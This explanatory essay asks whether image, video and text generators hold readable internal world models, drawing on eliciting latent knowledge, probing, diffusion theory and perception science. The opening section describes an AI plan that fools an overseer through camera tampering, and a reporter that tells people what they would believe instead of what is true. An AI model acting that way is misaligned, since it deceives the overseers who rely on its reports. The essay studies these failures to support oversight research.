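# Do generative models learn world models that overseers could read?

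## What an overseer could want from a generator's internal state

Generators are neural networks that learn to produce text, images, video or other data resembling their training data. A good generator's output looks as if it came from a model of a scene. Objects keep their shape, shadows fall on the right side, and a character who left the house in chapter two is still away in chapter three. Such output doesn't establish whether the network contains a model of the scene, so researchers study its activations, the numbers its inner layers compute while processing an input. The answer matters to an overseer, a person who has to judge what an AI system is doing, because the activations might contain facts about the depicted world that the output leaves out.

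*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which an overseer needs a fact that a predictor's output doesn't reveal. An AI system protects a diamond from thieves by running a vault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, people (or a model trained on people's judgements) rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest rating. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the ratings depend only on the predicted footage. Suppose one sequence ends with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that someone has tampered with so that it keeps showing a diamond.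 The predictor would correctly forecast footage of a diamond in its place, and the overseer still wouldn't know whether the real diamond was there.

More cameras would help up to a point, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. The alternative is to use the predictor's activations to find out whether the diamond is still there. To forecast correctly what a camera shows after someone has tampered with it, the network has to account for the tampering somehow, so its activations ought to differ between a plan that protects the diamond and one that only appears to. This argument gives more reason to expect the network to represent the tampering than the diamond's location. Once a recording has replaced the live picture, the diamond's location doesn't affect the footage, so a network trained only to forecast footage gains nothing by tracking that location unless later footage could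 reveal it.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot check the answer. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the trainer must change the model's architecture and training so that, after producing its normal output, it can also answer a question in ordinary language. The changed model must run in about the same time as the old one, do the original job about as well, and not give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one.

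The Alignment Research Center's 2021 work has no formal definition of "knows", only a list of signs that a network knows the answer to a question. The question concerns something definite in the outside world that matters to the training objective. Some feature of the network's computation correlates reliably with that thing, and the correlation is part of the reason the network does well. An overseer can ask simple questions, because learning that the footage doesn't match the room is enough to reject the plan, even without learning how the trick worked. But the answers still have to be translated into human terms. In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, the center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks "the diamond is in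 the robber's bag".

### How a text generator picks the next token

What an overseer could read depends on what the network computes and in what order. A text generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

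Most text generators compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take apart piece by piece. The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two parts each. An attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so that after layer ℓ

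h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

A researcher can save the residual stream at every layer and every position. If a story says that somebody put a ball in a box, the researcher can look in those vectors for a representation of "the ball is in the box". The generated text shows much less than the vectors, and less even than the model's output probabilities. If a fact raises a token's probability from 2% to 10%, the model will usually still sample a different token, so the text won't show the change.

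### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image or video

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Most diffusion models do this without operating on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, split the training into two phases, reasoning that most of the information in a digital image is detail that nobody perceives. They first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that shrinks the image and a decoder network that rebuilds it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers in each cell, called the compressed latent. They then trained the diffusion model to produce latents. The decoder turns the finished latent into an image in a single pass.

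Video models compress time as well. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on the open video generator of that name, describes an autoencoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and stores 16 numbers in each cell of the latent. A typical clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 holds about 224 million colour values, while its latent has 21 × 90 × 160 cells and holds about 4.8 million numbers. The transformer then groups the cells two by two, giving 75,600 positions, each covering roughly a 16 × 16 patch of pixels over four frames. These ratios are common, according to *RGBX-Next* (2026), though the newer HunyuanVideo 1.5, which *FrameForge* (2026) builds on, shrinks height and width by 16. The compression complicates any reading of the activations, because the autoencoder has already processed the picture, and a fact read from the activations may have been just as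 readable in the latent that went in.

Training uses real clips. Write z for the latent of a clip and n for random noise of the same size. *Wan*'s developers mix the two,

z(t) = t·z + (1 − t)·n

with t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and an encoded text prompt, and it learns to predict the difference v = z − n, called the velocity. A prediction of v amounts to a guess at the finished latent, since

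clean estimate = z(t) + (1 − t)·v

Other diffusion models predict the noise. Subtracting the right proportion of the predicted noise from the mixture and rescaling the result gives the clean estimate. Either way, each step produces a complete guess at the finished output.

The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to move the latent a little towards the clean estimate, and repeats. *Wan* takes around 50 steps. The early guesses are vague because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of all the clean data that could lie under the noise. If the noise still allows a ball on the left or the right, the best estimate blends the two. As the noise goes down, the possibilities narrow, so the overall layout settles early and fine detail comes late.

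At each step, a researcher can save three things: the noisy latent that goes in, the activations of every layer, and the clean estimate that comes out. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) recorded all three at six points during generation in models of human body movement, which work directly on joint positions, with no autoencoder. The model computes its clean estimate from the activations, the noisy input and, in some designs, the text, so the estimate cannot contain information about the outcome that those sources lack. The activations can contain information that the estimate lacks, because a network may compute something and drop it before the output. But when a simple reader does better on the activations than on the estimate, the estimate may still contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

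### Five claims inside "it has a world model"

Whether a generator "has a world model" cannot be tested as it stands, because the phrase has too many meanings. Researchers have applied it to networks that predict an environment's dynamics, to video generators and to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. Researchers also use different standards. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether an agent performs better with it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that their results then cannot be compared.

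The sense of "world model" that is useful to an overseer is the one in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a video generator as a model of the world's state followed by a renderer that turns the state into frames. The survey notes that the state is implicit in practice. No engineer built a component to hold it, so if it exists, it is somewhere in the activations, and someone has to find it and show that the generator uses it to produce frames. A scene variable is a fact about the depicted world, such as depth, speed or whether an object is present. A scene model is a set of internal variables that represent the state of the depicted world and that the generator uses to produce its output.

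Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned much of this into conditions that an experiment can check. Their definition depends on the network's internals because a table listing every sequence of moves could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, and they see no use in saying that the table models the game. The activations at some layer contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps them to a simplified description of the world that produced the input. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function gets the same description from the raw input, "emergent" if none gets it from the output, and "causal" if the description governs some aspect of what the rest of the network produces. They leave out how actions change the world. Adding change over time, and the vault's problem of whether to believe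 the reader, gives five claims.

| Claim | Kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Scene variables are decodable from the activations | Fit a probe on labelled scenes, score it on new scenes, and compare it with the same kind of probe on the input |
| The generator uses them | Intervention: change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, and see whether the output changes as predicted |
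| They change coherently, as a world would | Follow the variables and the output through many steps, and compare them with the rules of the depicted world |
| They include facts the output does not show | Fit equally flexible, equally well-tuned readers to the output alone and to the output plus activations, and measure the gain |
| A reader of them stays truthful where nobody can check | Train the reader on cases that people can check, then score it on cases where only the experimenters hold the answer |

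The probes in the table are usually linear. A linear probe predicts a scene variable from a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted on labelled examples. A variable is "decodable" if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations.

A simple example is enough to distinguish the claims. A video generator receives a few opening frames and continues them. A ball rolls left to right across a table, passes behind a box, and should come out on the far side.

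Suppose a linear probe predicts the ball's speed well on videos that weren't used to fit it. The generator might still draw each new frame by sliding a patch of ball-coloured texture along, without using the numbers that the probe reads. Li and colleagues describe a minimal version of this case, in which the activations fall into two blocks, the description is in one, and the rest of the network uses only the other. With enough activations to choose from, some weighted sum will often match some simple fact. To test whether the generator uses the variable, we can change the activations until the probe reads double the speed. If the ball then reaches the box sooner, the generator uses the variable. If it doesn't, the generator may still use it, since a transformer can store the same fact at several layers, and changing one of them may not be enough.

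Even if the intervention works and the speed and position variables steer the ball, they may do so only while the ball is visible. They could fade while it is behind the box, and the ball might then reappear late, in a different colour, or not at all. The video can be checked against the scene's rules. At half a metre per second, a small ball should disappear behind a box 25 centimetres wide for about half a second, or eight frames at 16 frames per second, and return at the same height and in the same colour. A video that passes this check doesn't show that the variables kept tracking the hidden ball, because a generator that has seen thousands of balls roll behind boxes could reproduce what usually happens next. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, call inferring an understanding of physics from realistic footage "visual conflation".

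A generator could track the ball perfectly without giving an overseer any new information, because anyone who saw the ball go behind the box can work out where it is from its speed and the width of the box. A fact is hidden only if the output doesn't settle it. Suppose the table has a trapdoor behind the box, someone pulls an unmarked lever in the opening frames, and the continuation ends while the ball is out of sight. The generated frames then fit a ball at rest behind the box and a ball on the floor under the table equally well. Training on many such tables, including clips in which somebody later lifts the box, would encourage a generator to represent where the ball is. As in the vault, the overseer saw the lever move but didn't know what it did.

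Testing for such a fact requires deciding what counts as the output. For a diffusion model, it could be the finished video or the clean estimate at some step. For a text generator, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, say that a model "knows" a fact at a layer to the degree that a linear reader can predict the fact from that layer, and "expresses" it to the degree that the answer predicts it. They also restrict the answer to a one-word yes or no. The length or phrasing of a free-form reply could hint at the truth, and a probe that picked up those hints would seem to reveal hidden information that anyone could have got from reading the reply.

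Finally, suppose the activations do encode the state of the trapdoor. The overseer cannot read raw activations and needs a reporter, a trained component that uses them to answer questions about the world. People can supply training answers for the clips they understand, where the ball rolls out again or the camera moves round the box. Two kinds of reporter would fit those answers: a direct translator, which reports what the generator's internal state represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe from the visible output. The two agree on every clip that people label correctly, so the overseer cannot tell from a good training score which one the training produced. They disagree on the clip with the lever, where the direct translator answers that the ball has dropped through the table and the human simulator answers that it is behind the box.

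## Why a generator might need a model of the scene: analysis by synthesis

A direct translator can report what happened to the ball behind the box only if the generator represents it. The oldest reason to expect that it does comes from the study of human perception. According to the theory of analysis by synthesis, people infer a scene by finding the causes that would have produced what they sense, which requires a model of how scenes produce images. The same model could be run forwards to generate images, so a network that has learned to make convincing images may have had to learn something like it.

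### Helmholtz's rule and a machine for recognising speech

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz stated the central rule in the 1860s. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) report in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that he believed people picture in front of them whatever objects would have to be there to cause the signals their nerves are receiving. He considered this an unconscious inference and, according to *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, thought scientists could study such inferences empirically. Ibn al-Haytham had the idea more than 800 years earlier, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

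Helmholtz compared the process to a syllogism with a probable premise. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer illustrates this with shaded dots in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). The major premise, learned from long experience, is that a dot with shade at the top is nearly always a hollow. The minor premise, which comes from the eye, is that this dot has shade at the top. The viewer therefore sees a hollow. If the viewer turns the page upside down, the same dots look like bumps.

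In the early 1960s Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens at MIT turned the idea into a design for a speech recogniser. Halle explains in *Speech Sounds and Sequences* that speech is difficult to recognise because speakers don't produce phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, as cleanly separated pieces. The vocal tract has inertia, so in fast speech it may only come close to one position before it has to move to the next. A listener therefore can't always cut the sound into segments and look each one up.

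Halle first considered a machine that stores every utterance along with its phonemes, and rejected it because the dictionary would be impossibly large. A machine could instead store the rules by which speakers turn phonemes into sound, apply them to every possible phoneme sequence, and keep the sequence whose sound best matches the input. This saves memory but takes far too long. Halle therefore added a preliminary analysis that only has to exclude nearly all the candidates, not identify anything for certain. The machine then applies the rules to the remaining candidates and compares the results with the input. If two sequences fit equally well, like "balm" and "bomb" in many American dialects, it prints both.

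Halle and Stevens (1962) describe the same loop in *Speech recognition*. The analyser generates patterns internally until it finds the one that best matches the signal. In *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961) used the loop to recover the changing resonances of the vocal tract, which are causes of the sound. They did this by comparing recorded spectra with spectra synthesised inside the analyser.

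### The formula, and a disc that could be a bump or a dent

Probability theory makes "the causes that would have generated the image" precise. By Bayes' rule,

P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a scene once the perceiver has seen the image. P(image | scene), the likelihood, is the probability that the scene would produce this image, and P(scene), the prior, is how common such scenes are. P(image) is the same for every candidate scene, so a perceiver who only wants the best candidate can ignore it, as the textbook Sinauer's *Sensation & Perception* points out. That leaves

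posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose a viewer sees a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. For illustration, assume that bumps and dents are equally common, that light comes from above 90% of the time, and that shape and light are independent. Assume also that a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below looks bright at the top with probability 0.8, while a bump lit from below or a dent lit from above looks that way with probability 0.02, because of an odd stain or reflection.

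| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, lit from above | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 87.8% |
| Dent, lit from below | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 9.8% |
| Dent, lit from above | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 2.2% |
| Bump, lit from below | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.41, gives the posterior, so the viewer should be about 88% sure of a bump. The two leading explanations have the same likelihood, so the difference in their posteriors comes entirely from the prior on light. If the viewer turns the picture upside down, the same arithmetic gives 88% for a dent, as in Gigerenzer's dots.

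Now suppose the viewer notices that the only lamp in the room is on the floor, and the probability of light from below rises to 90%. The original disc, bright at the top, is now 88% likely to be a dent. The viewer only had to change the prior. Peters and colleagues give this as an advantage of modelling causes, because when somebody walks from indoors to outdoors the light source changes but the physical relation between light and images doesn't. A viewer who had only memorised "bright at the top means bump" would still call the disc a bump.

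The same prior and likelihood are enough to generate pictures. Sampling a shape and a light direction from the prior, then an image from the likelihood, produces pictures with the right mixture of shadings. A computer graphics program with randomly chosen settings works this way.

### Searching for causes in a photograph

Unlike the disc, which has four candidate scenes, a photograph has too many to list. Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, take up Halle's problem, starting with a toy world of letters and bars. In this world, an image that looks like a B with a black bar across it could also be several letter fragments that happen to line up with the bar. The prior gives the B a higher probability because such an alignment would be a coincidence. With more kinds of object, more combinations can produce the same image, so the search gets harder.

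In their answer, simple cues such as edges quickly suggest objects, and a slower check uses a generative model of each suggested object to test whether it accounts for the pixels. If the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, the system synthesises each one and keeps the F if the F explains almost all the features.

Yuille and Kersten also describe a program that does this for photographs. It divides the image into regions and explains each one with a model of a face, a letter, a texture or a shaded surface. It then makes random changes, such as splitting, merging or relabelling regions, and accepts or rejects each change according to how well the result explains the image. In one photograph, a face detector proposed a face in the bark of a tree. The program rejected it because another model explained those pixels better, a comparison that a face detector alone could not make.

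### If seeing is too fast for a search

People recognise things too quickly to have run through hundreds of candidate scenes. Peters and colleagues cite classification times of 150 to 200 milliseconds, and experiments in which people extracted the meaning of images shown for 50 milliseconds or less, in some cases as little as 13. In many of these experiments, a second image, called a mask, immediately followed the first. Physiological evidence suggests that such a mask blocks signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones. The brain would seem to need those signals to compare a synthesised image with the real one.

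Yuille and Kersten reply that when the quick cues are strong enough, the percept can form before any check begins. This accounts for easy images but doesn't explain how a single quick pass could recover details such as the three-dimensional shape of a stranger's face.

The perceiver can also learn the inference in advance. The Helmholtz machine, a neural network design from the mid-1990s, has generative connections that run from hidden causes down to the image and recognition connections that run from the image up to the causes. Training alternates between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. In the wake phase, the recognition connections interpret real images, and the generative connections learn to reproduce the activity in each layer from the layer above. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce made-up images, and the recognition connections learn to recover their causes.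 After training, the network needs only one upward pass to interpret a new image. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the network does the work of the search once, during training. Yuille and Kersten noted in 2006 that the approach had worked only on simple visual stimuli.

With amortised inference available, the speed of recognition no longer rules the theory out, but it doesn't support it either. People take longer to recognise difficult images, whereas a strictly one-way network takes the same time for every image. This difference seems to favour iterative inference, but Peters and colleagues report that the networks that best match human accuracy and timing are discriminative, meaning they are trained only to map images to answers. Many of these networks do have feedback connections. The review concludes that recognition times leave the question open.

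### Evidence from monkeys and people

Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, built a network that learns the inference in advance and compared it with brains. They used a graphics program that draws a face from 200 numbers for its shape and 200 for its skin texture, plus the directions of the light and head. They rendered many random faces and trained the network to recover these settings from each picture. In a single pass, the trained network matched the accuracy that a random search through the program's settings took hundreds of steps to reach. As an alternative model, they used VGG, which other researchers had trained on millions of labelled photographs to tell people apart, and tuned it further on synthetic faces from the same graphics program.

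The brain data came from earlier recordings in three face-processing areas of macaque monkeys, made while the animals viewed 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses each. In the first area, neurons respond mainly to the direction of the head. In the second, they respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profile. In the third, they respond to a particular person seen from any direction. Yildirim and colleagues measured how strongly each of these three patterns appeared in each area, did the same for three layers of each network, and correlated the results. The correlation with the brain data was r = 0.96 for the inverse-graphics network and r = 0.36 for the recognition network.

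The figure of 0.96 summarises only nine coefficients, for three patterns in each of three areas, so it does not amount to a nearly complete account of the neurons. The most distinctive part of the match, the mirror-symmetric middle stage, also has a simpler explanation. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) showed nine views of each of many objects to AlexNet, a network trained only to recognise objects. They measured mirror symmetry with an index that is near zero when a layer treats all views alike and high when it distinguishes views but not mirror images. For faces, chairs and aeroplanes, the index stayed below 0.1 through the convolutional layers, which process the image region by region, and rose above 0.6 in the first layer that combines all regions. The index did not jump in this way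 in an untrained copy of the network.

Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the jump to the training task. Learning to tell left-right symmetric objects apart encourages a network to represent a mirrored image with a mirrored pattern of activations. Summing the activations over the whole image then removes the difference between the original and its mirror image. This explanation doesn't require the network to represent shape or light as variables. The effect appears even when the training images contain no faces, and also in a VGG network trained on face identity. Winrich Freiwald, who made the original monkey recordings with Doris Tsao, co-wrote both papers.

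Recognition networks don't account for everything in these areas, though. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* (2020) proposes generative models as one possible alternative.

Yildirim and colleagues' experiments with people are harder to explain by recognition alone. Participants saw two faces, one after the other, and judged whether they belonged to the same person, over 96 pairs in each of three experiments. Depending on the experiment, the second face was an ordinary rendering, a grey sculpture with no skin colour, or a flat texture distorted by a fish-eye effect. The task was hard, and participants got 66%, 64% and 61% right, respectively. The inverse-graphics network's similarity ratings correlated with the proportion of people answering "same" at r = 0.71 for ordinary faces, 0.62 for sculptures and 0.55 for flat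 textures. The recognition network's ratings correlated with people's answers about as well for ordinary faces, but significantly less well for the other two.

The inverse-graphics network had an advantage here because it represents shape and texture separately, which the recognition network does not. The researchers could give shape a weight of 0.98 for the sculptures and 0.43 for the distorted textures, choosing the weights that made the network itself most accurate. The theory would predict this advantage, but the separation came from the graphics program that the researchers chose.

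They also tested the hollow-face illusion, in which people see the inside of a mask as a normal face lit from the wrong side. As the experimenters gradually turned a face inside out under a fixed light from above, people judged that the light was moving. The network's estimate of the light's direction also shifted, starting at the same point as people's, when the face became hollow. Its training had included no hollow faces. Yildirim and colleagues add that an ordinary network trained to estimate light direction might make the same mistake.

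Typical images are poor evidence in this debate because all the candidate models handle them well. Egger, Siegel and colleagues, in *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations*, therefore used severely distorted images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, synthesised images that recognition models classify differently. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until, for example, one model assigns a high probability to a 3 and another assigns an equally high probability to a 7. People then rate how likely each digit is, and their ratings count against at least one of the models. For handwritten digits, an analysis-by-synthesis model predicted the ratings best. For small photographs of objects, the best model combined discriminative and generative training. Models trained only to map images to labels did worse, but none fully explained people's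 ratings.

Peters and colleagues, who come in roughly equal numbers from the generative and discriminative camps, expect the brain to use some mixture of the two approaches. One possibility is a fast learned pass followed by slower generative refinement when an object is partly hidden, the image is noisy or the situation is new. They also note that imagining a picture activates the visual cortex, and that decoders fitted to brain activity during seeing also work during imagining. The human visual system can therefore clearly generate imagery, but this doesn't settle whether it uses that ability to see.

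### Using a generator as a classifier

In 2023 researchers tested image generators on perception directly, by putting them into Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally common beforehand, the most probable label for an image is the one under which the image itself is most probable:

P(label | image) ∝ P(image | label)

A diffusion model doesn't output P(image | label), but its training error provides a usable substitute. Take the latent of the image, mix in noise n to get z(t), and have the model predict the noise from the mixture and a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". Do the same with "a photo of a dog". For each label, average over many draws of noise and many noise levels:

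error(label) = average of ‖n − predicted n(z(t), t, label)‖²

A low error corresponds roughly to a high likelihood, so the method picks the label with the lowest error. Like Halle's slow machine, it tries every candidate and keeps the best match. With 1,000 labels and 100 draws of noise for each, classifying one picture takes 100,000 passes through the network.

*Your Diffusion Model Is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion, without further training. Stable Diffusion recognised objects well, though not as well as the best discriminative models, and it was better than them at matching images to captions that differ only in how they combine the same things. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared such classifiers with people. One test used pictures that combined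 the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People tend to go by the shape in these pictures, while standard image classifiers tend to go by the surface. The classifier made from Google's generator Imagen chose the shape in 99% of the cases where it chose either one. Its mistakes on distorted images also resembled human mistakes more closely than earlier models' mistakes did.

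Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) suggest a reason for this robustness that doesn't involve a scene model. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, they trained generators as classifiers and got the best results to date on five benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a single cue, such as a grassy background behind cows, gives the right label. A generator has to account for everything in the picture, so it learns the cow as well as the grass. Its representations may therefore be richer, but they could still capture only shapes and textures in the image, without representing depth or light.

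The results also vary with the test. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on more than 30 tasks about how objects and attributes combine. Performance depended on the kind of image, and for some kinds it was sensitive to how much weight each noise level received.

A more basic limitation for an overseer is that these classifiers compare prediction errors at the network's output and never examine its activations. They show that the generator's probabilities distinguish a cat from a dog, which is useful, but someone must list the labels first. Other researchers have fine-tuned generators to output depth, which also requires people to choose the variable and supply examples of it.

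### Who supplies the scene variables

In most of the systems described so far, people supplied the variables and the system had to find their values. Halle's recogniser starts with a list of phonemes and rules for pronouncing them. Yuille and Kersten's program has separate models for faces and letters, which it learned from labelled examples. The shape and texture numbers in Yildirim and colleagues' network come from a statistical model of 200 laser-scanned heads. The Helmholtz machine comes closer to a modern generator because it learns its own hidden causes, but nothing in its training makes those causes correspond to shape or light.

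A generator trained on pixels receives no scene variables. It is trained to match the distribution of images, and many different sets of variables can produce the same distribution. Peters and colleagues, making this point about brains, note that a graphics program that stores the position of every corner of a bear could produce exactly the same images as one that stores only the bear's size and distance. Researchers therefore can't assume that the brain uses the same variables they use to describe the world, and have to find out by experiment.

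With the numbers above, 41% of discs are bright at the top, 41% are dark at the top, and 18% are neither. A generator that draws single discs in those proportions has learned everything it can from the images, and it doesn't need variables for the direction of the light or for whether the disc is a bump or a dent.

A generator has more reason to model larger scenes, because the more effects a cause has in the training images, the more the generator gains by representing that cause. Suppose the images show ten bumps under a single light, all bright on the same side. The generator has to make them agree, and the easiest way may be to set the bright side once, in an internal variable, and use it for every bump. But that variable might mean only "bright at the top". If the images also contain posts that cast shadows on the ground, the generator can use a variable that represents the direction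 of the light for both the bumps and the shadows.

Yildirim and colleagues also tested whether a network would find the variables for itself. They replaced the graphics program with generic networks that learned to compress and rebuild face images, and kept the same design for the part that reads the image. None of these versions reproduced the full pattern in the monkey areas. They concluded that the network had to infer the face's three-dimensional shape and texture. The networks were small by current standards, and the experiment measured how closely they resembled a monkey's brain, so a network could fail it and still represent shape in some other form. In this case, though, learning to reproduce face images did not lead a network to the variables that the graphics program had supplied.

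## How a generator could succeed without a coherent model of the scene

Yildirim and colleagues' compression networks reproduced faces without finding the variables of the graphics program. A large generator might do the same with whole scenes. For example, it could get every small region of a picture right without representing what the regions have in common.

### Pictures made from local patches

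A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would never produce a new picture. Its clean estimate would average all the images that could lie under the noise, and with a finite training set the only candidates are the training images x₁, …, x_N:

clean estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z(t) − t·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)²)

By Bayes' rule, each weight is the probability that its training image is the one under the noise. Early in generation, many images have some weight. As t approaches 1, the divisor shrinks towards zero, so the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, even if others are only slightly farther away. Moving towards an image also makes that image more probable, which pulls the sample further towards it. The sampler therefore always ends on a copy of a training image.

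Anything original in a diffusion model's output must then come from its failure to reach this optimum. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this failure to the design of convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood and apply the same network weights at every position. The best possible denoiser under those two restrictions has the same form as the formula above, but each pixel gets its own set of averaging weights. The denoiser compares the noisy patch around a pixel with every patch of that size in the training images, wherever it occurs, and uses the comparisons to weight an average of the patches' central pixels.

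Their simplest example is a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels. A closed ring of six pixels shows the same effect with less arithmetic. Black is −1, white is +1, and each patch consists of a pixel and its two neighbours. Halfway through generation, at t = 0.5, the odds of white against black are exp(4S), where S is the sum of the noisy values the denoiser uses.

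| Pixel | Noisy value | S for its patch | Weight on white, using the patch | Weight on white, using the whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 92% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 97% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 4% | 60% |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 40% | 60% |

The ideal denoiser gives every pixel the same estimate, and the ring ends up all white. The local denoiser turns pixels 1 to 3 white and pixels 4 to 6 black, a picture that isn't in the training set. A finished ring is stable if each pixel has the majority colour of its patch, meaning that it matches at least one neighbour. Twenty rings are stable, and eighteen of them are not in the training set. The number of these new stable pictures grows exponentially with image size.

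To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They first had to measure the size of the neighbourhood the network used at each step, and found that it shrank as generation went on. The training sets were handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. The formula accounted for a median share (r²) of between 0.89 and 0.96 of the variation in the network's pixels, depending on the network and the data.

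The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula did too when given the same noise. In the late steps its patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a sleeve without any information about how many sleeves are elsewhere. Because the formula predicts the picture without representing the number of sleeves, an overseer would have no reason to expect a sleeve count in the activations of such a network.

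*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same kind of patch matching for diffusion models that work on discrete symbols. There too, the best predictor goes back to using the whole image once the patch is as large as the image.

### What attention adds

Most current generators use attention, which lets every region of an image draw on every other. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unchanged formula with a publicly available network that has attention layers and was trained on small photographs. The median r² dropped to 0.77, well above the 0.48 that the ideal, memorising denoiser reached on the same images. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from part of the formula's mosaic, often by separating the object from a smoother background.

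The design of the network may matter less than this suggests. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel. On small photographs, a transformer in which every patch can attend to every other patch turned out about as local as a convolutional network. Both resembled the best possible linear denoiser, a classical tool called the Wiener filter. This filter splits an image into the patterns along which the training images vary most, and multiplies each pattern by

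λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the variance of the pattern across the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise. Patterns that stand out from the noise pass through, and the rest fade. In ordinary photographs neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the filter relies mostly on neighbours. In a set of centred faces it doesn't, because the two eyes vary together, and the trained network's sensitivities followed the face as well.

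They then added a letter W in a random colour to every training image, faint in one version of the experiment and stronger in another, and trained new convolutional networks from scratch. At low noise, the networks' sensitivities took the shape of the W. The colour of the W is a very simple hidden cause that affects many distant pixels, and the networks learned to pool those pixels. This gives some support to the idea that a generator will learn a shared cause, such as the direction of the light, if the images depend on it enough. But a linear filter can do the same pooling from correlations alone, so long-range coordination isn't by itself evidence of a scene model.

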